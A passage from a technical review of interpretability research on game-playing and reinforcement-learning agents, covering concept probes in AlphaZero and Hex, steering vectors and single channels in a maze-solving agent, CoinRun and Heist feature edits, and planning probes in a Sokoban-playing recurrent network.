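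To relate concepts to the network's output, "Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" predicted the network's estimate of the game's result from the concepts alone. When the only concepts were differences in the number of pieces, the fitted weights approached the pieces' conventional values by about 128,000 training steps. With Stockfish's broader concepts, material mattered early in training, and king safety and mobility became important later. Imbalance had almost no weight, even though probes could read it from the network's early blocks. These are correlations across positions, so they don't show that changing the network's representation of king safety would change its evaluation.

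The probes also don't predict which moves a network will prefer. In one well-known opening, two of four trained networks gave about 90% probability to one reply, and the other two gave 86% or more to another. Many experts consider the replies equally good, so the difference doesn't indicate a flaw, but it shows that networks that share concepts can still strongly prefer different moves.

Testing which concepts the network uses is harder in chess than in photographs, because the rules of chess link concepts together. For example, if a queen shields its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, so a researcher can't change one concept without changing the other. Editing the activations avoids this problem, but according to the preprint it may push the network into states that never occur in play, with incoherent results.

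### Smaller chess boards

Hammersborg and Strümke's agents are much closer in size to the maze network. One plays on a 4 × 5 board and has 32 filters per convolutional layer, and the other plays on a 6 × 6 board and has 64. Hammersborg and Strümke trained probes for four concepts on 500,000 positions each, half with the concept and half without.

On the smaller board, the agent learned to represent a material advantage first, then a threat to the opponent's queen, and then a threat of checkmate. But probes detected only weakly whether it was in check, even after it had learned to draw almost every game, which is the correct result with perfect play. Hammersborg and Strümke suggest that check matters less on such a small board because the balance of legal and illegal moves is different. The weak result is also consistent with the agent representing check in a way that their sparse whole-board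 probe missed, since a king can be in check on many squares and from many directions.

On the larger board, probes could detect both a material advantage and a threat of checkmate before the network had any training. The researchers think this was because of the network's size and its skip connections, which carry information past some layers unchanged. Without the untrained baseline, the same result in the trained network would have looked like learned chess knowledge.

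### Probes and behavioural tests in Hex

Lovering and colleagues also tested whether their agent could use the concepts their probes found. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of pieces. One basic pattern is the bridge, in which two pieces share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other and connects the pieces. The researchers studied nine such patterns in an AlphaZero-style agent on a 9 × 9 board. Its network isn't convolutional. The first layer multiplies the flattened board by a matrix of weights, so the agent has to learn which cells are neighbours.

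For each concept, the researchers generated 2,500 boards. Boards without the concept had the same pieces, but the pattern's pieces were scattered. As a control, the researchers rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which preserves the information but destroys its meaning in Hex. Selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the original boards minus its accuracy on the rearranged ones, was high for most concepts that were about to decide the game. It was low for two patterns that occur along the edges, perhaps because these have so few possible arrangements that a probe can recognise them even on rearranged boards.

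The behavioural tests used 100 boards per concept. In a bridge test, the opponent plays in one cell of the bridge, and the agent loses unless it fills the other. By the end of training, the agent could use all the patterns that help form a connection. It did worse with "dead" cells, which can't affect the result no matter who fills them, and still made pointless moves in about 25% of these tests. Such moves often don't hurt the agent's chances of winning, so its reward did little to discourage them.

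The agent began to improve on the behavioural tests before the probes became more accurate. Its search can find the winning reply by trying it, even if the network doesn't yet represent the pattern. Training then teaches the network to imitate the search. Researchers who want to compare a probe with behaviour should therefore test the network's own choice of move as well as the full agent's.

Success on both kinds of test doesn't establish a causal link. Lovering and colleagues didn't check whether the agent plays badly on the boards where the probe fails. They also acknowledge that an agent could pass all the tests for connecting patterns by using a more general skill, interrupting a chain that is about to win.

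### Concepts that unfold over several moves

Some concepts describe a plan, so no single position is enough to define them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, defined such concepts by comparing a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with one that it rejected. They looked for a vector v with few non-zero weights such that

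v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻

at every step t, where zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations for the preferred and rejected lines. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. This replaces labels with AlphaZero's own preferences, so nobody has to name the concept in advance.

The researchers kept only vectors whose example positions helped an earlier version of AlphaZero choose the same moves as the final version on new examples. Four top grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in a total of 13 of 52 puzzles before studying examples, and in 24 of 51 new puzzles afterwards. There was no comparison group, and the researchers acknowledge that the examples may just have prompted the players to look for unusual moves. The results suggest that the vectors correspond to something teachable, but not that AlphaZero's moves depend on those vectors.

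Searching for a concept without labels can also find the wrong one. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for the value of a position, the reward an agent can expect from it, in convolutional agents that play Pong. One player's gain is the other's loss, so they trained a probe to give opposite answers for the two players' views of the same moment. In the policy network, the probe instead found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. These also reverse when the view changes, so they satisfied the training rule as well as value would. A probe trained with labels did find a value signal there, but the researchers didn't measure its accuracy.

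Testing whether an agent uses a concept also requires following the agent over many steps. Suppose a change to its activations lowers the chance of the right action from 100% to 98% at each step, and success requires 50 right actions in a row. The chance of success falls to 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. In other tasks, an agent can correct a wrong action on the next step, so a large change in one output may hardly affect the result. A TCAV score for a single action would not reflect either effect.

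### Matching single neurons to logical formulas

The method for agents that most closely follows Network Dissection comes from *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Huang and Zuo, 2025). They applied it to small fully connected networks that play blackjack or land a simulated spacecraft. These networks take a short list of numbers as input, so they have no filters or spatial grid.

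The method treats a neuron as active when its value is above zero and records which of 10,000 states activate it. It then searches for the logical formula, with up to five terms, that best matches those states. It again measures the match by IoU, but over states instead of pixels. One blackjack neuron matched "the player's total is 17, 18, 19, 20 or 21" with an IoU of 0.92.

These scores aren't comparable with Network Dissection's, because a formula can be true of most states. Another neuron scored 0.89 for "the total is not 9, 10 or 11". If that formula held in 85% of the states, a neuron that was always active would score 0.85.

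To test their labels, they changed the input so that a formula no longer held. When they changed the player's total from 20 to 14, the first neuron's value fell from 2.04 to −1.03, and the network switched from "stick" to "hit". This confirms the label for that example, but any competent blackjack player would make the same change, so the experiment doesn't show that this neuron caused the switch.

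According to the published weights, each unit of the neuron's activation adds 0.371 to the score for "stick" and 0.157 to the score for "hit". At an activation of 2.04, that favours "stick" by (0.371 − 0.157) × 2.04, or about 0.44. Whether losing this advantage would change the decision depends on the other neurons. A direct test would keep the total at 20 and set only this neuron to zero.

### Concepts that a probe can read but that don't govern behaviour

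In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson compared probe accuracy with how much concepts matter for playing strength. They trained versions of Stockfish's neural evaluation, each with one concept hidden from the training data, and had them play each other. The concepts included some that chess players value, such as having the only pair of bishops, and one that should be irrelevant, having exactly five pawns on dark squares. They concluded that linear probe accuracy is a somewhat unreliable guide to a concept's importance.

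*Encoded but Not in Control*, an October 2026 robot study by Jiang and colleagues, shows that a network can encode information that rarely guides its actions. Probes could identify the newly named object, but the two probed networks reached for it in only 13.0% and 1.3% of simulated trials, and in 10.8% and 4.2% of trials with real robots. The study's policies are large networks that combine vision and language, so the result may not carry over to small convolutional agents.

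The probes' task was easy. The simulated set had ten scenes with six possible targets each, and the instructions differed only in the object name. Because only ten names occurred, any test instruction the probe classified correctly must have appeared word for word in training, paired with another scene. The probes were also essentially perfect before the researchers fine-tuned the networks for the robot tasks, so the probes' success afterwards is not evidence that fine-tuning taught the networks to identify the target.

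The networks made some use of the instruction. Replacing it with a random sentence cut success on the original tasks in the same set of scenes from 98.2% to 64.9% for one network and from 98.5% to 52.8% for the other. But robot training data often pair each scene with a single task, so a policy can learn to choose the object from the scene alone. In both networks, fine-tuning made the activations for the instruction vary more with the scene and less with the named object. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that this shift caused the failures. Testing that would require changing the activations and watching where the arm goes.

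## Single channels and steering vectors in policies that solve mazes

Mini and colleagues studied a maze-solving network and found that editing its activations changes where the agent goes. The network comes from the same project as the agent that ran past the coin. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares nearest the top-right corner of a randomly generated maze. Mini and colleagues then tested the agent with cheese anywhere in the maze.

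In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a "decision square". In 5,239 such mazes, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Otherwise it usually headed for the corner, but sometimes it went to neither. A regression on three distances predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes. The agent was less likely to reach cheese that was far from the corner or the decision square. Straight-line distance helped predict the outcome even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, although only the steps affect how soon the agent gets its reward. The researchers conclude that the network pursues several goals, and that the layout of the maze affects which one determines where the agent goes.

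### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The researchers looked at the 128 channels of the layer about halfway through the network. Channel 55 had positive values at the cheese and negative values elsewhere. Setting the whole channel to zero made the agent slightly less drawn to the cheese and had no other obvious effect. The researchers found ten more channels that tracked the cheese's position by moving it around and watching how their values changed.

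They then tested whether these 11 channels affect the agent only through the cheese's position. If so, replacing their activations with those from a different maze should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the cheese is somewhere else in the second maze, the agent should act as if the cheese were at that location. In 200 mazes, swapping in activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Even if the channels encoded position perfectly, the first figure would be below 100%, because the new position may lie along the same route and the agent often ignores distant cheese.

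A second version of the test included a control group of 11 randomly chosen channels. The table shows the average change in action probabilities over all free squares in 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position matters only for the first group, as expected. But if those channels encoded only the cheese's position, the 0.88% should be close to zero, and it is higher than either figure for the other channels. Mini and colleagues suspect that they had picked channels with a large effect on behaviour in general. The average also includes many squares where the routes to the cheese and the corner coincide, which lowers the measured effect of the cheese.

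### Redirecting the agent with one activation

Mini and colleagues next set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position matching a square they chose. They left the other 32,767 activations in the layer unedited, yet the agent often went towards that square and ignored the real cheese.

To measure this, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and computed

path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

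where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n correct moves on the shortest path to the target. On 13 × 13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 with channel 55 alone. It rose to 0.695 when they instead set one activation in each of the 11 channels to +1.0. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better still.

These figures are probabilities per move, not success rates. At 0.647 per move, the agent would follow a 20-step path to the end only about once in 6,000 attempts. The average also includes squares on the way to the top-right corner, which the agent tends to visit without any edit. The edits raised the path probability at every distance from that route but worked worst for squares far from it.

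Because real cheese worked better than the edits, Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other mechanisms for seeking cheese. That is plausible, but some of the gap may come from the edit itself, since raising one position per channel only crudely imitates the pattern that real cheese produces.

The 11 channels all respond to the cheese, but later layers do not all use them in the same way. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, while editing channel 42 affects only certain parts of the maze.

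Mini and colleagues first described channel 55 as part of the agent's "motivation" to seek cheese. A reader objected that the channel might only encode where the cheese is, in which case editing it resembles moving the cheese. The results of swapping the channel's activations between mazes fit the reader's description well. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze with cheese near the top-right corner, the agent went to that position. It ignored the copied position when they came from a maze with cheese far from the corner, just as it often ignores real cheese there.

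### The cheese vector

Before finding channel 55, the researchers had already weakened cheese-seeking with a simpler method. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, with the mouse (the agent's figure in the maze) on its starting square both times. They then subtracted the second set of activations from the first:

cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

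For example, if a layer had only two activations, (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the vector would be (1, 1). The real vector has 32,768 entries. In tests on 100 mazes, subtracting this fixed vector at every step made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding random numbers of similar size made its behaviour incoherent, so disruption alone doesn't explain the effect.

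When the mouse is on the starting square, subtracting the vector gives exactly the activations of the maze without cheese. Mini and colleagues note that this may not hold once the mouse has moved. But each activation in this layer depends on only part of the picture, so the result is still exact if neither the starting square nor the mouse's current square affects the activations that the cheese affects. When the mouse is far from the cheese, the vector therefore does little more than hide the cheese, so cases where the mouse is close are more informative. The agent behaved just as it did without cheese in some mazes but not in others.

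A concept activation vector (CAV) for cheese would be computed from many mazes with cheese and many without. The cheese vector comes from a single pair of inputs that differ only in the cheese, so things that often appear with cheese can't affect it the way grass affected the vector for horses. But it works in another maze only if the cheese there is within about two squares of its original position. Later work on robots averages over many examples instead. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) includes, as a baseline, a vector computed by subtracting the average activations of failed attempts at a task from those of successful ones.

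Turner, one of the maze researchers, later tried the cheese vector on the other 14 networks from the same project, which were trained on mazes with the cheese in smaller or larger regions near the corner. The vector worked on the networks that go out of their way for cheese, although one result was ambiguous because that network rarely did so.

### A second vector, for the top-right corner

Turner also built a vector for the top-right corner. The agent is more drawn to this corner when a corridor leads all the way there, so Turner opened such a corridor in a maze and subtracted the original maze's activations from those of the altered one. (The formula in the main text of the 2023 paper reverses this subtraction, but its appendix matches Turner's version.) Adding this vector made the agent more likely to go to the corner. Adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

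Each vector works in only one direction. Adding the cheese vector doesn't increase cheese-seeking, and subtracting the corner vector doesn't keep the agent away from the corner. Turner had no explanation for this, but it may follow from how the vectors were built. Subtracting the cheese vector is roughly like removing the cheese from the maze, and adding the corner vector is roughly like adding the extra corridor. The opposite edits may fail because they would add cheese where there is already cheese, or remove a corridor that isn't there.

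The transfer results fit this explanation. Corner vectors often worked in other mazes, but a vector from a small maze sent the agent towards the middle of a larger maze. A small maze's top-right corner is nearer the middle of the picture, so the vector probably represented a position in the picture rather than "the corner" in general.

### Channels for directions in the last convolutional layer

Later in the same network, single channels seem to represent where to go next. A follow-up analysis, *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, compared two mazes that differed by one wall, so that the way to the cheese was up in one and right in the other. In the last convolutional layer, the total activation of channel 121 was high when the way was up, and that of channel 73 was high when the way was right.

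When channel 73's total was above 30 at a decision square, the agent went right in 98% of mazes, wherever the cheese was. Going right led to the cheese in 98% of these mazes when the cheese was near the top-right corner, as in training, but in only 33% when it was elsewhere. In the other 67%, going right led to the corner. A researcher who had tested the channel only on training mazes could easily have labelled it "cheese to the right".

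The follow-up also tested channel 121 by setting it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where the agent seldom needs to go up. The agent found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40% with the channel intact. However, direction, like the cheese's position, is spread over many channels. Setting 16 important channels to zero in one maze changed the agent's action probabilities a lot, but the agent still headed for the cheese.

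### What the selection by eye leaves open

These results show that single channels can carry a concept the agent uses, but not that they carry it better than combinations do. Network Dissection scored every filter by the same rule and repeated the count on randomly rotated axes. Mini and colleagues picked their channels by looking at them and made no such comparison. Cheese is also a small yellow object in a picture with few others, so some filters might track it even in an untrained network.

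A fairer test would measure how often each channel's highest activation falls on the cheese, then repeat the measurement for random directions, an untrained copy of the network and a fitted combination of all 128 channels. The +5.5 edit also needs a control, such as the same edit in an unrelated channel. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of a Sokoban agent, notes that such work on mazes finds concepts without analysing the algorithm that uses them.

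### Removing obstacles from an agent's view in CoinRun

Mini and colleagues compare their results with a 2020 analysis of an agent that plays CoinRun, a video game in which it jumps over enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. The agent's network has five convolutional layers, and the 2020 researchers found the clearest features in the third, which has 32 channels. The network also predicts the agent's chance of completing the level, so they could estimate how much each activation contributed to that prediction. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to look for a few combinations of channels, with no negative weights, that together account for most of these contributions.

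Most of the combinations were close to a single channel, although the method could mix channels. This is better evidence for single channels than choosing them by eye, but the method could not have found a combination with a negative weight, such as A − B in the example of horses and grass.

The researchers tested two of the features by editing the next layer's weights so that it ignored the feature's direction. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent hit when it failed.

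| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Ignores buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Ignores left-moving enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Each edit mostly caused the expected kind of failure. Enemies can turn around, which may explain why collisions with enemies moving right also rose. But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible to the original network, it hit them in 32.20% of levels. The edited network must therefore have had other ways to detect buzzsaws, much as the maze network probably has other ways to find cheese.

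One CoinRun feature responded both to coins and to a white marker in the top-left corner, which indicates that the agent is running right at full speed. Coins never appear in the left half of the screen, so a later layer can distinguish the two by position. A score that pools all positions, as Network Dissection's does, could miss the second meaning or make the feature look polysemantic. This problem is less common in photographs.

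Features also seem more likely to have a clear meaning when the training levels are more varied. Two researchers judged, on average, about 20% of the features interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels and about 84% in networks trained on 100,000. They could sometimes guess which network they were judging, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Tracing a cheese probe back to the filters

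A probe finds a direction in a layer but doesn't explain how the network computes it. ReLUs make this hard to work out from the weights, because the input determines which filter outputs they set to zero. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) avoid this problem in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* by training agents without ReLUs. Each filter instead computes two weighted sums of the same patch and multiplies them. These agents did about as well as ordinary ones in four games, including the maze game.

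A product of two sums can always be rewritten with squares:

ab = ((a + b)/2)² − ((a − b)/2)²

The filter's output is therefore one squared pattern match minus another. For a weighted combination of filters, the same algebra gives a longer list:

output = λ₁(f₁ · x)² + λ₂(f₂ · x)² + …

Here x is the patch, each f is a fixed pattern called an eigenfilter, and each λ is that eigenfilter's importance, which can be negative. A researcher can compute the eigenfilters and their importances from the weights without running the network.

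Oozeer and colleagues trained probes to separate 2,000 mazes with cheese on one particular square from 2,000 mazes without cheese. A probe on the output of the first convolution was already almost perfect, which suggests that cheese is easy to detect and is weak evidence about what the network learned. The task also didn't require the probes to recognise the cheese's position, because no maze had cheese on another square.

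They then arranged a probe's weights in a table with one row per channel and one column per position. If a single channel, or one fixed combination of channels, had carried the concept, one component would have accounted for the whole table. The largest component explained only 30% of the variance, and it took 16 components to explain 90%. This suggests that the representation is spread out, but many sets of weights can separate such easy examples, so the spread may partly come from how the probe was trained.

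They traced the largest component's direction back through the preceding layer. The main positive eigenfilter responded most strongly at the cheese but also responded to other things, and the main negative one cancelled much of that other response. The combination works like A − B in the example of horses and grass.

Oozeer and colleagues call the single-channel axes uninformative because each channel has only two eigenfilters, while the probe's direction has many. But this difference follows from the algebra, so it is not evidence against single filters. Any single product gives at most two eigenfilters, whatever the channel represents, and a combination of many channels can have many more.

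The study's causal evidence is also limited. In its ablations, the study kept only the most important eigenfilters for each channel or action and tested whether the agent still solved mazes. It did not remove the eigenfilters behind the cheese probe, which would have tested whether the agent uses the probe's direction to find cheese.

### An agent with several targets

A maze with only one kind of target can't show whether a network represents different targets in different channels. A 2026 study used Heist, a maze game in which the agent collects blue, green and red keys, in that order, to unlock the way to a gem. The researchers trained a network with five convolutional layers and ran it through the same maze four times, with the same moves, changing only the object at the end of one corridor.

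They found no separate channels for the four objects in the later layers. The same channels responded to all four, at different average levels. Their averages rose and fell together across the four runs, with mean correlations of 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in the next. Some correlation is to be expected, because the maze and the agent's moves were identical in all four runs.

The researchers then added one constant to every activation in a layer, without selecting a single channel or fitting a direction. In a maze with four arms and a different object in each, the unedited agent took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 in the last convolutional layer made it take the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key in 52% of trials. The researchers suggest that the shift imitates a later stage of the game, since average activations rise as the agent collects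 keys.

In the first layer, by contrast, several single channels detected one particular object with over 90% accuracy, but a linear probe on the whole layer identified the agent's current target with only 20% accuracy, no better than guessing. A probe on the whole layer can always reproduce the output of a single channel, so either it trained badly or the two accuracies measure different tasks, since recognising a blue key is easier than working out whether the agent still needs it.

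The researchers also trained sparse autoencoders to check whether the shared channels mixed separate features for each object. The learned features were shared too, and one feature could draw the agent to different objects depending on its value. But most of the values that worked were above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, so these results may not show how the network normally chooses a target.

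Another experiment kept activations within their normal range. In the last convolutional layer, activations were strongly negative in areas the agent still had to visit, and moved towards zero as it collected the objects there. When the researchers set the activations in three arms of the maze to zero, the agent always went to the fourth, whichever object was there. Editing 13 of the 32 channels was enough to keep it out of an arm. This is strong evidence that the agent uses these channels to decide where to go. But setting them to zero also removes any other information they carry about that part of the maze, so the agent may avoid an arm because it no longer detects a path there.

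## Single channels against linear probes in agents that play Sokoban

The maze studies left open whether single channels represent a concept better than combinations do. Researchers have compared the two more directly in an agent that plays Sokoban, by scoring single channels, linear probes on all the channels and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features on the same concepts in the same layer.

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and 8 × 8 squares inside the outer walls. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, gains 1 for each box it pushes onto a target, loses 1 for each box it pushes off, and gains 10 for finishing the level.

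### A network that runs three times per move

The agents use an architecture from 2019 called Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC). A ConvLSTM is a convolutional layer with a memory. For each filter at each square it keeps two numbers, a cell state c and a hidden state h, and updates them by

c = f × (previous c) + i × j
h = o × tanh(c)

The layer computes the values f, i, j and o, called gates, with 3 × 3 convolutions over the encoded board, the hidden state of the layer below and its own previous hidden state. If f is close to 0, the layer keeps almost none of the old cell state. The multiplications apply to each filter separately.

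The network has three of these layers, each with 32 filters. It runs through all three layers three times before every move, and each run is called a tick. That gives nine layers of computation per move, and the memory carries over to the next move. A final block takes the last layer's hidden state and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of future reward.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a recurrent network with 1.29 million parameters for 2 billion steps. It solves 99.3% of ordinary test levels, 76.6% of medium ones and 42.8% of hard ones. When the researchers made it stand still for six steps at the start, it solved 81.3% of medium levels and 49.7% of hard ones. Without this delay, the agent sometimes walks in a circle before touching any box. The six forced steps removed about 75% of the circles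 that began in the first five steps. The network apparently uses the extra time for computation, and probes offer a way to find out what it computes.

### Reading planned moves from one square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, probed a DRC agent that they had trained separately, for 250 million steps. They gave every square of the board two labels:

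- Box direction: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off this square, or "never".
- Agent direction: the side from which the agent will next step onto this square, or "never".

Both labels depend on what the agent does later in the episode, so the researchers could assign them only after the episode ended. A probe that predicts these labels from the agent's current activations is predicting the agent's future behaviour.

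One probe used only the 32 cell-state activations at the square itself, which takes 160 weights for the five classes. Another used the 3 × 3 patch centered on the square, which takes 1,440. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from a different set of levels, which keeps near-identical frames from appearing in both sets.

They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of real cases that the probe finds):

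F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Most squares have the label "never", so the reported score is the average of the F1 scores for each label. Probes on the activations did far better than probes on the raw board. The larger patch helped the raw-board probes a lot but barely helped the activation probes, so the network seems to store the plan for a square at that square.

The raw board is a weak baseline, because a probe on one square has no information about walls elsewhere, while the network's activations at that square already reflect much of the board. An untrained network would have been a better control, though results from training partly make up for its absence. Bush and colleagues probed 50 versions of the agent saved during the first 50 million training steps, and the versions with more accurate probes also tended to gain more from extra thinking time. Training therefore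 made the probes more accurate, but many things improve together early in training, so the correlation is weak evidence about whether the agent uses the plans the probes detect.

### How a plan forms

When the researchers drew the probe's outputs as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Many routes formed over successive ticks, as segments growing forward from a box met segments growing backward from a target. Several routes could grow during the same tick.

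The agent also appeared to correct its plans. In one level, the shortest route for a box ran through a corridor, but pushing the box in would have cut the agent off from another box. The arrows first followed the corridor, then switched to a longer route around it a few ticks later. Routes also formed in levels from which the researchers had removed the agent, so the network can plan for boxes without a player to push them.

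These are selected examples in levels designed to make plans easy to see. A broader test covered 1,000 episodes in which the agent had to stand still for five steps. The probes' F1 rose over the resulting 15 ticks, as one would expect if the network were still improving its plan.

### Sending the agent the long way round

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one, for the agent in some levels and for a box in others. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar length instead.

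| Layer edited | Agent route: probe | Agent route: random | Box route: probe | Box route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, but their results varied widely between the five draws, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points for agent routes. Some random disturbances evidently steered the agent away from the short route, which in these levels leaves only the long one. The probe vectors were much more consistent, with standard deviations of at most 2.4 points. Each figure comes from 200 levels, but these are rotations and reflections of only 25 designs, so they are not 200 independent tests.

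For box routes, the success rate of edits rose from 56.2% in the first layer to 80.6% in the third. The probes were about equally accurate in all three layers, so their accuracy would have been a poor way to choose which layer to edit.

### The smallest edit that changes a probe's answer

Bush and colleagues added the same vector whatever the activations were. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried adding a fixed multiple of the probe's weights in their own agent, it began to act at random. They therefore looked for the smallest change that raises the probe's score to a chosen target α. If p is the probe's weights for the desired answer and h is the list of activations at a square, the edit is

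new h = h + p × max(0, α − p·h) / |p|²

The change is along p because a step at right angles to p would make the edit larger without affecting the score.

For example, let p = (3, 4), h = (1, 0.5) and α = 30. The current score is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 5, so it has to rise by 25. The squared length of p is 9 + 16 = 25, so the edit adds 25 / 25 = 1 copy of p. The new activations are (4, 4.5), and their score is 12 + 18 = 30.

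In this case, adding p without scaling would have given the same result. With α = 10, the minimal edit would add only (0.6, 0.8). If the activations had been (5, 5), with a score of 35, the minimal edit would add nothing, while adding p unscaled would raise the score to 60.

The edit is minimal for the probe but may not be the most natural one for the network, because it follows the probe's weights. These can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations, as Pahde and colleagues found in image classifiers.

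### Which readable concepts control the agent

Taufeeque and colleagues used the kind of single-square probe that Bush and colleagues had invented, but applied it to both the hidden and the cell states. They added probes for the next box the agent will move and the next target it will fill. They then edited the activations at every step and checked whether the agent followed the edited plan.

| Concept | Probe F1 | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
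|---|---|---|---|
| Box directions | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent directions | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

(The box-direction edits come from the revised paper of 2025. An earlier version gave 43.7% and 77.8%.)

The probe for the next box had a slightly higher F1 score than the probe for agent directions, but the agent rarely responded to edits made with either one. Their F1 scores alone were therefore a poor guide to whether editing would work.

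The agent doesn't push a box where it would get stuck, so some edits fail however well the probe captures the plan. For the best-case column, Taufeeque and colleagues therefore tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. But three attempts would raise the success rate even if there were no dead ends. If each box-direction edit worked independently 49.3% of the time, at least one of three would work in 87% of cases, more than the observed 82.5%, so the column doesn't show that dead ends caused most of the failures.

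The 7.1% for agent directions seems to contradict the 90.1% to 98.8% that Bush and colleagues achieved with agent routes. The agents and the edits differ, but the choice of levels probably matters most. In ordinary play, the agent must stand on a particular side of a box to push it in a given direction, so the box plan largely determines the agent's path. Bush and colleagues used levels in which the agent was free to choose its route.

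Taufeeque and colleagues found the same pattern in a level with one box next to its target and two equally good paths for the agent. Without edits, the agent took three steps along one path, turned back and took the other. Editing the agent directions on only the first step made it commit to either path. When they built a similar level with two equally good paths for the box, only editing the box directions had this effect. So the network uses agent directions, but mainly when the box plan doesn't determine the agent's path.

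An edited plan may also not last. In an almost empty level, the researchers edited the agent's plan during the first four steps to give a box a winding route. The agent followed this route until the edits stopped, then switched to one with fewer turns.

The agent's behaviour had suggested that the network represents whether the agent is currently walking in a circle, but a linear probe for this reached an F1 of only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. The researchers conclude that the network doesn't represent this, although it could do so in a way that a linear probe misses.

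### Why value needs the whole grid

The results for the agent's value, its prediction of future reward, were the opposite of those for its planned moves. A probe on a layer's whole grid explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in value, depending on the layer, while probes on single squares explained only 41.0% to 79.2%.

The whole-grid probe has 6,400 inputs per layer, but it still explained 95.2% to 99.5% when Taufeeque and colleagues reduced these to 64 by averaging each channel over the board. They think the probe counts the squares that the agent will step on, since the agent loses 0.1 points with every step. If a channel is 1 on those squares and 0 elsewhere, its average over a board of 100 squares is 0.12 when the agent will step on 12 of them and 0.24 when it will step on 24. The value at a single square is only 0 or 1, so it can't distinguish a short plan from a long one.

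If that explanation is right, the network may store only a plan, from which the final block computes the value, so the probe's success isn't evidence that the network stores value as a separate concept. The researchers also checked whether the single-square probes picked out the values of competing plans, but saw no such pattern.

### One channel against all 32

Taufeeque and colleagues first noticed the features for the agent's next move with an SAE trained on the last layer's hidden state. It took the 32 activations at one square and kept the eight strongest of its learned features. They then saw that four of the original channels seemed to carry the same information, one for each direction, and compared all three methods:

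| Next move | Single channel F1 | Linear probe F1 | SAE feature F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 91.7% (channel 29) | 91.7% | 84.1% |
| Down | 88.8% (channel 8) | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Left | 85.1% (channel 27) | 85.0% | 76.2% |
| Right | 91.7% (channel 3) | 92.2% | 85.8% |

On average, the single channels scored 89.3%, the probes 90.2% and the SAE features 83.4%. Combining all 32 channels therefore raised the average score by less than one percentage point over single channels. In the image classifiers that Fong and Vedaldi studied, combinations scored at least twice as high as single filters.

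The SAE features scored 5.9 points lower than the channels, entirely because of lower recall. Their precision was slightly higher on average, 95.7% against 94.2%. For "left", the SAE feature was right 96.1% of the time when active but detected only 63.2% of the cases, while the channel detected 84.6%. Keeping only eight features per square may partly explain the lower recall, since it can discard real but weak signals.

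The differences were smaller for features of the board itself. The channel for targets reached 97.8% and the SAE feature reached 98.0%. Positive values of channel 7 marked targets and boxes that the agent still had to deal with (F1 92.8%), and negative values marked targets that already had a box on them (93.0%). The SAE used a separate feature for each group, with scores of 90.7% and 91.6%.

This is the scheme from Shi and colleagues' example of superposition, h = f₁ − f₂, but a target can't be both filled and unfilled. Sharing a channel therefore doesn't harm the network, and there is no ambiguity for an SAE to remove.

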